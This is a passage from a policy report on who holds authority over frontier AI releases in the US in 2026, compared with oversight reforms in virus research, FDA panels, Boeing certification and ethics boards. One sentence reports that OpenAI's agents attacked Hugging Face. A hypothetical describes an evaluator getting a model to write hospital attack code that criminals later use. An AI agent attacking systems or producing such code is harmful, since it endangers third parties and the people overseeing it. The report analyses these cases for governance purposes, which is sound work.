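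Cairncross left later that month, and Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) cites a former official who said this could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official said Clayton would fill the post only until the Senate confirmed a successor. Until then, he leads the intelligence community (which includes the NSA), the task force, and the National Cyber Director's office, which reportedly asked developers in September to let American authorities test models before AISI. The three bodies are less able to check each other when one person leads them all.

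The table compares May 2026, just before the order, with early December.

| Body | Formal authority over releases | Information | Money and staff | Decisions it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None in either month | Tests models by agreement; no public reports since June | Small budget; no permanent head since July | Supported Fable 5's return; disputed part in its suspension |
| NSA | Now labels covered models, but cannot stop them | Can test models that developers offer; extent not public | Not public | None known |
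| National Cyber Director | None in either month | Not public | Office has shrunk during Trump's second term | Reported request that delayed AISI's access |
| Commerce Secretary | Export-control powers in both months | Can draw on CAISI | No reported change | Suspended and restored two Anthropic models |
| Super Intelligence Force | New in October; recommends only | Not public | Not public | None known |
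| Developers | Decide releases, subject to export law, in both months | Know most about their own models | No reported change | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |

### What money and staff can buy

CAISI is small compared with its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, and they differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan.

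AISI's resources have probably improved its testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that went unreported, because officials had stopped it from publishing and may have kept its findings out of the companies' reports too.

AISI lost early access to new models in September despite a larger budget. Cairncross gained influence over CAISI while his own office was shrinking. Money and staff seem to help a tester learn more, but its influence over releases depends much more on who has to listen to it.

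The same comparison helps to forecast the effect of bills in Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. These changes would make CAISI harder for an administration to abolish or sideline, but would not give it a say over releases. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI oversee the licensing of private auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. CAISI would gain formal authority over the auditors, but neither would gain any over models.

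### Transfer, new power or new people

If the American changes moved authority from CAISI to the security agencies, CAISI should have lost something that they gained. It lost its lead on national-security assessments, at least for cyber capabilities, and the NSA gained the right to set the benchmark. White House officials also gained control over whether CAISI publishes. But CAISI never had the power to stop a release, and Transformer's sources said in July that it was still testing models. Its public reports stopped, and nobody took them over. A count of how many unreleased models CAISI and the NSA each tested before and after June would show how much of the testing moved, but no such count is public.

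Another explanation is that the government took power from companies. The order did not do this formally, because its review is voluntary and Commerce's export powers predate it. In practice, though, developers lost some of their ability to launch a model on their own. Commerce overrode Anthropic in June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. If a developer now needs officials' consent in practice, its power to initiate a release would fall from 1 to 1/3 on Coleman's measure, while its power to hold a model back would be unchanged.

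It is hard to say how much of that loss came from the reform, because models became much better at cyberattacks in the spring of 2026 and officials might have intervened more under the old arrangements too. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so if officials came to have just as much influence over releases that raise biological risks, the order probably wasn't the cause. The four known disputes were mostly about cybersecurity, so they don't allow that comparison. A clearer sign would be a developer declining the voluntary review and releasing a covered model without reprisal.

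A third explanation is that the officials changed while the law hardly did. CAISI has had two directors and an acting head since April. Cairncross gained influence in June and was gone by the end of November, and Clayton's influence comes from holding several posts at once. This explains the pace of change well, but it doesn't explain the NSA's role, which is written into an order that a new official would inherit, or the halt to CAISI's reports, which outlasted Fall by more than three months. The halt probably depended on Cairncross if CAISI starts publishing again now that he has left, but if it doesn't, the change has become part of how the government works.

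The evidence best supports a limited transfer of authority among officials. No American agency gained a new legal power to stop a release, but the lead on cyber assessments and the control of publication moved from CAISI towards the NSA and the White House. Developers lost real authority more because Commerce was willing to use its export powers than because of the reorganisation, and much of the remaining loss is probably due to the individuals in charge.

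### The accord's committees and auditors

The companies have until at least the end of December 2026 to set up the auditors and board committees described in the White House Accord, so for now the comparison can cover only the accord's promises.

The reform changes formal authority over releases very little. An auditor who can only report scores zero on both of Coleman's measures. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already delay a launch, and Anthropic's board could already order executives to hold a model back.

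Giving the committee more information could change more. If an auditor gives OpenAI's committee evidence that management had not shown it, the committee can overrule recommendations it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose management understands a model's risks 90% of the time, and the committee's chance of understanding them rises from 20% to 50%. The share of cases that management effectively decides, because it understands the risks and the committee does not, then falls from 72% to 45%. Authority would move from management to the committee without any change to the company's charter.

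The gain could be smaller in practice. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may withhold information to avoid being overruled, so executives might tell a better-equipped committee less. The committee members might also leave the investigating to the auditor, and auditors will probably depend financially on the companies they audit.

The accord may also affect CAISI, although it gives no one power over the unit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. A developer could cite a private audit as a reason to decline a CAISI test, and CAISI would lose information it gets only by consent. Alternatively, an auditor's findings could show CAISI what to examine. Comparing the number of models each company lets CAISI test before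 release in the year before the accord and the year after would indicate which is happening.

To measure the effect on decisions, someone would need each company's record from before the auditors arrive, showing how many releases its board committee reviewed, what evidence the committee saw and how often it delayed or changed a release. OpenAI keeps this record confidential. Without it, it would be unclear whether a delayed launch in 2027 was the first result of the accord or something the committee was already doing.

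## Comparing with reforms of oversight in other fields

CAISI's new position is six months old, and the accord's first deadline has not yet passed. Other fields have a longer record of reforming shared decisions, and researchers have counted some of the results. The four cases in this section are dangerous virus research, new drugs, aircraft and medical studies. In each, several bodies review a request to proceed, and at least one of them can refuse it. Some reforms moved the right to decide, some mainly moved the work of reviewing, and some left a body with its title but less influence.

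### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 two research teams tried to publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted to *Nature*.

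The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The journals' editors asked for an opinion from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel with 25 voting members. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that withholding publicly funded results at this stage for fear of misuse had no precedent. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December the board voted unanimously that the papers should be published only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. The board could not enforce this advice, but both journals held the papers back.

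According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board still wanted the details to reach people with a legitimate need to know. For an AI model, the equivalent would be releasing it to trusted partners.

In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva gave the opposite advice. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed its letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

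The board said it changed its mind because the research looked less dangerous than it had at first. Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that there was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them and that no agency was willing to run one. Both reasons may have mattered. If Berns is right, the board's first recommendation failed partly because it depended on an organisation that did not exist.

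The Dutch government claimed a formal power to stop one of the papers, insisting that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He obtained one in April under protest. Dutch courts never finally settled whether a scientific paper needs such a licence. As with Anthropic's models in 2026, the power came from export law rather than from any body that specialised in the risk.

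#### The rules that followed

In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing this kind of research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the proposal had still not received an official response when the two papers arrived. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the flu researchers acted before the government did. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause to about a year, and they also decided when to end it.

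In March 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to review projects involving 15 dangerous germs and toxins. In September 2014 it announced that universities and institutes would also have to review their own projects, a rule that took effect a year later. In October 2014 it paused new funding for experiments that could make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them. The department's reviewers relied on the NIH to refer proposals to them, and by 2023 they had seen only a handful. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft had a similar weakness when executives decided which releases it reviewed.

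A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline.

These reforms moved formal authority to the people who fund and host the research, and moved the decision from publication to the start of a project. The advisory board got no veto, and it had not met for more than a year when the NIH dismissed 11 of its founding members in July 2014. Its later recommendations still shaped the rules of 2017 and 2024, but it advised on policy rather than individual papers. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

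Nobody can recall the flu papers or a model's weights once they are published, but the obstacle that Berns described is much smaller for hosted models. Anthropic could run its own trusted-partner programme for Mythos, whereas no agency would distribute the missing details of the flu papers. The later reforms are harder to apply to AI because they relied on the US government's power to make review a condition of its grants. AI companies mostly train models with private money, so a similar check before training would need a new law.

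### Drug advisory panels

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before deciding, the FDA can consult a panel of outside experts, who usually vote in public, but it does not have to follow their vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, used the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug advisory panels held from 2010 to 2021 to compare the panels' votes with the agency's later actions. By November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. Among votes on new drugs, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 that panels supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. For approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable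 one.

Many of the FDA's approvals against a panel's advice therefore came after companies had time to gather more evidence, so the agency was not always overruling its experts on the same facts. One year after the vote, it had approved 85% of the drugs that panels supported and 12% of those they opposed.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that the panels persuaded the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that panels may predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the FDA may organise them to favour the result it wants. It could do this through its choice of temporary members, who cast half the votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compared temporary and permanent members over 88 meetings. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the majority of permanent members 80.7%, a difference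 that could be due to chance. This is some evidence that the FDA does not choose temporary members to get the result it wants, though it could also influence a panel through the question it asks.

#### Losing influence by not being asked

The panels' influence fell mainly because the FDA stopped consulting them on most drugs. Daval and colleagues counted 50 panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They also cite an earlier finding that panels reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. If the FDA agreed with its panels 88% of the time in both years, its decisions would have matched a panel's vote on roughly 44 of every 100 new drugs in 2010 and about 5 in 2021, a drop that the agreement rate alone would not show.

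The FDA usually chooses whether to hold a meeting, so no law caused the decline. According to AJMC, a journal on managed health care, Daval told a conference that the agency has to explain the lack of a panel only in limited cases.

The decline then became deliberate. In September 2025 the FDA's head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, said the agency wanted to get away from panels on individual drugs because he didn't think they were needed, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. A senior official quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* later called the meetings slow and costly, and complained that companies curate the speakers and that some panellists don't read the material. These are serious objections, but fewer meetings also leave less of a public record. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant,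 says in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* that people who think the FDA got a decision wrong can often turn to the panel's transcript.

The FDA held no advisory panel meetings on drug applications between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Across all the products it regulates, it held 14 panel meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

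The FDA also departed from its advisory panels' votes more often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted three departures in seven votes that year, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, because three or more departures would happen about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16%.

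The FDA also used newly formed "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said a change to warning labels was "based on" one of them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim question whether it was lawful to use these panels in place of advisory committees. When an official can pick both the advisers and the questions, the advice can still appear to come from outside the agency but be much less independent.

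#### A partial return

Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA began to use its panels more. It had twice rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment, and its staff called the new application "not interpretable". A panel nevertheless voted 10 to 3 in favour in late July, and the FDA approved the treatment in August, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The panel may have changed the result, but the FDA's new leaders had already agreed to reconsider the application.

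Another panel had voted 6 to 3 in April against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant, because members doubted that the trial's design justified switching patients to it so early. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca's SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* reports that the FDA approved it anyway. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began recruiting panel members across the country and called the panels a cornerstone of its work. By December the agency had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The panels' recovery may not last, because the FDA's leadership changes so often.

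The FDA's legal power and the panels' power to advise stayed the same throughout, but influence moved from outside experts to the agency's staff and leaders, then partly back. CAISI's loss of its public reports is similar, because in both cases officials could reduce an adviser's influence without abolishing the adviser or changing the law.

The 88% figure does not apply to AI. A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, so a panel advises officials who must approve or reject it. CAISI may advise officials who have no duty to decide, while the developer goes ahead with the release. A better measure to borrow is the share of new models on which officials seek outside advice.

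### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Because the work is enormous, the FAA has long let some of the manufacturer's engineers check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to its staff. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer arrangement in which the company chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers.

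The FAA kept its formal authority over the aircraft, but it lost much of its real authority because Boeing did more of the checking. A House committee reported in 2020 that about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. In a 2016 survey of the unit, 39% of respondents said they had experienced or seen undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane might stall, and it relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. The FAA had also delegated approval of MCAS to a unit within Boeing. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. About three weeks before the first crash, a new law had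 pushed the FAA to delegate more work.

#### Taking powers back

After the second crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's certification, but European officials now insisted on their own review and cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. They already had the power to do this, and their decision to use it reduced the FAA's influence abroad without changing the FAA's own powers.

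In December 2020, Congress changed the formal arrangements through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the members of a manufacturer's unit. It can't delegate certain decisions about critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about such systems, and a supervisor who interferes with unit members can face a fine.

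The FAA had also taken back a narrower power without a new statute. Every plane needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and Boeing's unit had often issued them. In November 2019 the FAA announced that it alone would issue them for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after production faults. In September 2025 it returned part of this power, letting Boeing issue certificates for both planes in alternate weeks.

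The results are mixed. The FAA probably examines new designs more closely, but Boeing was still waiting at the end of 2025 for approval of two further MAX versions. A problem with the engines' anti-icing system, rather than the reform, accounts for part of that delay. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against unit members, but managers could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs.

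In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA had taken over issuing certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing before that plane left the factory, but this did not help it see what had happened earlier on the production line. An official who approves frontier model releases but sees only the company's final report would be in much the same position.

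The Boeing case is a reason for caution about the White House Accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors. Boeing, like the companies in the Gujarat audit trial, had power over the people checking it. But the FAA could refuse to certify a plane or cancel the delegation, and it eventually restricted Boeing's deliveries and its delegated powers. No American regulator has comparable authority over an AI company's auditor. Delegation failed even though the FAA had a veto, so it is likely to be less safe where no regulator has one. A voluntary audit still adds something where there was no check before.

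*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven American regimes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It found that such regimes work less well when any of four elements is weak: an institution with the capacity to lead, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The accord provides some checks on compliance but no enforcement. Before the crashes, the FAA had strong enforcement powers but too few people to check how Boeing used the powers delegated to it.

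### One ethics board for studies at many sites

Medical studies need approval from an ethics board, which in the United States is called an institutional review board. When 20 hospitals took part in a study, 20 boards might review it. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a nine-site study that led to the exchange of more than 15,000 pages, with no discernible effect on participants' protection. The study was observational and low-risk, so it isn't a fair test of what local boards catch in drug trials.

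The NIH began requiring a single institutional review board (IRB) for most of the multi-site research it funds in January 2018. A wider federal rule followed in January 2020, as *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* explains. Formally, this moved the power to approve a study from many boards to one. But each hospital can still refuse to take part, and it remains responsible under the federal rule for protecting the people it enrols.

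#### Did approval get faster?

The largest comparison covers trials from before the mandate. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) examined records from 2,225 North American sites in nine heart trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median time to regulatory approval was 78 days at the 798 sites that used a central board and 165 days at the 1,209 that used a local one. The median time until the first patient joined was 199 days with a central board and 287 days with a local one.

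A gap of almost three months is large, but nobody assigned sites to one kind of board at random. Big university hospitals may have been both slower at everything and more likely to use their own boards. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 85 sites, supports that suspicion. It found that approval took 103 days longer at sites affiliated with major research universities. Sites that used the standard national agreement for relying on an outside board had the longest median approval times, longer even than sites that used local review.

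A pilot in a flu vaccine trial had a better result. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports a mean of 81 days at the 13 sites that handed over their review and 121 days at the one site that did not. One comparison site is too few to conclude much, and the costs were higher than estimates for local review.

Ethics review may not have been the main cause of delay. Before the mandate, a federal advisory committee argued in comments published by HHS, the US health department, that such review adds only modestly, if at all, to the time between planning a study and recruiting patients. Goyal and colleagues also found that contracts took a median of 143 days, slightly longer than regulatory approval, and faster ethics review would not help a hospital that was still negotiating its contract.

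#### The checks that stayed

*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop of research-oversight leaders from 47 institutions and agencies. Most institutions that had handed their review to a single board still required researchers to submit the study internally. Some checked only practical matters, such as whether the pharmacy could handle the study, while others reviewed nearly all the ethical criteria again. The institutions had a reason to keep checking, because they remained responsible for what happened at their sites. Much of the paperwork also moved to the lead research team, which now had to pass questions between the single board and each site.

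According to Green and colleagues, the single board can act against a study but not against an individual researcher, who still answers to the hospital. The board may also know too little about state laws or local patients. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, a 2024 survey by Morain, Bollinger and colleagues, 18 of 20 experts agreed that local review should protect the rights and welfare of local participants, but only 9 thought current procedures took adequate account of those participants' characteristics. The survey records opinions rather than harm, and researchers have mostly measured speed, an emphasis that *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* criticises. It is therefore hard to know whether the reform made participants any less safe.

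The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the research the agency regulates. Ropes & Gray (2026) still listed it only as a potential rulemaking in July. Riddle's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* argues that the rule would shift power from hospitals to the companies sponsoring trials, because sponsors would have the final say over which board reviews their trials. Riddle works for Advarra, which sells such reviews and could benefit from the shift. If Riddle is right, a reform meant to remove duplicate work would also let the company under review choose its reviewer.

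#### One large mistake instead of several small ones

A single board also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose 20 hospitals plan to join a study with a serious hidden flaw, and every board has a 20% chance of missing it. If 20 local boards judge independently, an average of four hospitals start the study. If one board decides for all of them, the average is still four, but there is a 20% chance that all 20 hospitals start it and an 80% chance that none does. With local review, one board's objection can also alert the others.

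National regulators of hosted AI models resemble the local boards, since the EU and China can each keep a model out of their own market while it remains available elsewhere. If they all relied on one country's tests, that country's tester would be like the single board. The comparison fails for downloadable models, because a release in one country reaches all the others.

Agreements between CAISI and AISI to accept each other's findings could also disappoint developers, as the single-board rule disappointed researchers. If each institute still answered to its own government for missed dangers, it would have good reason to repeat the other's tests. Much of the duplicate work may remain when a reform transfers the review without transferring responsibility for it.

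### Which kind of change each reform made

| Reform | Formal powers that moved | Who gained influence | Who lost influence | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research rules after 2012 | Review before funding, to federal agencies and research institutions | Funding agencies | Advisory board, on individual papers | Pauses in funding; few projects reached the health department's reviewers |
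| FDA's reduced use of panels | None | FDA staff and leaders | Outside experts | Panels reviewed far fewer new drugs; more departures from their votes in 2025 |
| Aircraft certification after 2019 | Approval of Boeing's unit members and issue of certificates, to the FAA; some certificates later back to Boeing | FAA and foreign regulators | Boeing's managers | Closer review of designs; missing bolts still got through |
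| Single ethics board | Approval of the study, from local boards to one board | The single board and whoever chooses it | Local boards | Probably faster at some sites; much duplicate work remained |

Authority moved most clearly in aircraft certification, where Congress and the FAA changed who could approve people and planes. The single-board rule also formally moved authority, but where hospitals repeated the review, it mainly gave research teams more work. The drug panels and the biosecurity board kept their titles, but officials consulted them less on individual decisions.

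The American AI changes of 2026 most resemble the case of the drug panels, which partly recovered within months of a change of leadership, without a new law. If CAISI lost influence in the same way, a new director with support from the White House could restore much of it as quickly, and a successor could take it away.

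## Assigning responsibility when several bodies took part

An investigator cannot tell from the law alone who should answer for a bad decision, because influence can shift while legal powers stay the same. The investigator also has to find out what each body did, which is hard if a developer proposed the release, a committee approved it, two teams tested the model and a minister chose not to intervene.

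### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or by blaming everyone. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and would instead judge each person's own contribution.

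Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets two conditions for blame. The person's act or omission must have helped to cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. People in large organisations have a ready excuse for each condition, and Thompson limits all of them:

- "Someone else would have done it." If this excuse worked for one person it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. An act therefore counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other people's acts.
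- "I didn't know." Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff were under pressure to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice." This usually means that every option was unpleasant. The official still answers for choosing among the options that were realistically available.

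The voting rule affects how plausible the first excuse sounds. Suppose three reviewers all approve a dangerous model. If each had a veto, any of them could have stopped the release, so none can claim that refusing would have been pointless. If blocking took two objections, no reviewer could have changed the result alone, so all three can make that claim. The claim fails Thompson's test, because each approval would have been decisive if one of the other reviewers had objected. Requiring two objections blocks fewer safe models than giving each reviewer a veto, but it also gives careless reviewers a more plausible excuse.

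Even when an investigator has blamed each person fairly, the harm may be far greater than any individual's fault. Thompson proposes making particular people responsible in advance for monitoring the organisation's structure and correcting its defects. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. METR's social ties to AI company staff are an example of this tension.

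### What accountability requires

A person can deserve blame even if no one can make them answer for what they did. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

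The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it, and bad publicity can also be a consequence. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. California requires developers to publish a report at release, which makes accountability possible, but somebody still has to read the report and question the company.

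Bovens also describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member equally, or each individual according to what they did. Courts often choose the organisation, which saves them from working out who inside it was at fault. When California sued in November 2026, the only defendants it named were OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, though it included unnamed defendants it may identify later. Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive personally in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

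### Mutual insurance or conflicting demands

Most large organisations answer to several forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Scholars disagree about whether this is a problem. Colin Scott argued in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) that overlapping overseers can compensate for each other's failures, since a court or an auditor may still catch what a regulator misses.

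In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), Jonathan Koppell studied ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. People who called for ICANN to be accountable wanted different things: that it disclose its performance, face penalties, obey those in charge, follow the rules, or meet the needs of users. Koppell thought that an organisation trying to meet all these demands could end up satisfying nobody, and called this "multiple accountabilities disorder".

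Each account fits some of the events of 2026. When officials stopped CAISI from publishing, AISI's findings still appeared in developers' technical reports, as Scott would have hoped. But in September, Anthropic and OpenAI could not satisfy both the White House's reported request and Britain's wish for early access.

When several bodies make demands, it helps to ask whether an organisation could meet them all at once. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California issued subpoenas and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These bodies wanted much the same information, so one full account of the incident would have largely satisfied them all. Their overlap served more as a backup, in case one of them failed to get the information, than as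 a source of conflict.

### Does handing over a decision shift the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested in a laboratory whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else make an unfair choice. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and left the other two players 1 point each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

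In another version, A could leave the choice to a die roll with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. The table gives the average number of points the punishing players took away.

| What happened | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
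| A handed the choice to a die, which picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A handed the choice to a die, which picked the fair split | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Handing the choice to B removed more than two thirds of A's punishment, and far more A players delegated when punishment was possible (56%) than when it was not (17%). Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, the punishers did not learn to blame A more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

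The die results matter for AI because companies increasingly delegate decisions to machines. Players who delegated the choice to the die escaped some of the blame, though less than those who delegated it to a person. An AI agent is neither a die nor a person, so the experiment can't show how much blame a company would escape by blaming its agents.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. On this measure, a company cannot shed much blame by choosing a lenient reviewer. Suppose observers expect a dangerous model to have a 20% chance of release. The company then hands the decision to a reviewer who misses 80% of dangerous models, and the reviewer approves it. The company raised the chance from 20% to 80% and the reviewer raised it from 80% to 100%, so the company bears three quarters of the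 responsibility. If the company had picked a reviewer who misses only 20%, and that reviewer had approved the model, the reviewer would bear all of it.

Involving someone else does not always spare the decision-maker from blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce an unfair decision that another player had made. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients punished both players more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker announced it. The spokesperson's style of delivery accounted for the increase. A company that blamed its auditor for a bad release might likewise only make the public angrier at both.

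#### When nobody is clearly decisive

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied a different way of losing responsibility in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants could take money and have a laboratory mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in groups, mainly because they thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter. The effect also appeared when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice, and it grew when participants repeated the task.

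Competing developers are in a similar position if they believe a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, because each can argue that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its marginal risk analysis, and it is sound if the same capability is available elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way about the others, they can all release dangerous models and none will accept responsibility. A committee whose members each hold a veto is less prone to this problem because one refusal is enough to block a release, although members may still leave the work to each other.

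#### From students to boards

These experiments show that blame can shift even when everyone can see who did what. They are weaker evidence about how much it would shift after an AI disaster. In the Zurich study, a player who lost four points lost only about 12 Swiss francs. The players were anonymous strangers with no professional duties or reputations to protect. A minister or a safety committee has a recognised job, and the public might not excuse them for handing it to someone else.

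The experiments also excluded the ordinary reasons for delegating. B knew no more than A, whereas a board may hand a technical question to testers because they understand it better. The punishing players always knew who had made the choice, but the public often doesn't. That could make blame easier to shift in practice, or it could lead people to blame the most famous person or organization involved.

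### Four questions for each body

An investigation can start by asking the same four questions about everyone who took part:

1. What did it know at the time, and what should it have found out?
2. What could it have done?
3. What was it obliged to do?
4. Who can sanction it?

The answers should come from documents written before the outcome was known, because people remember their doubts differently after a disaster.

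#### A release that caused harm

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 May. In March, an outside evaluator gets the model to produce working attack code for hospital computer systems in 2 of 40 attempts, and sends the company a full report. A product manager summarises the report for the safety committee as "isolated failures", and the committee, which can veto the release, approves it in one afternoon. Government testers try an earlier version of the model for ten days, find nothing serious and raise no objection. In June, criminals use the evaluator's method to shut down 30 hospitals' appointment systems.

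| Body | What it knew | What it could have done | What it was obliged to do | Who can sanction it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
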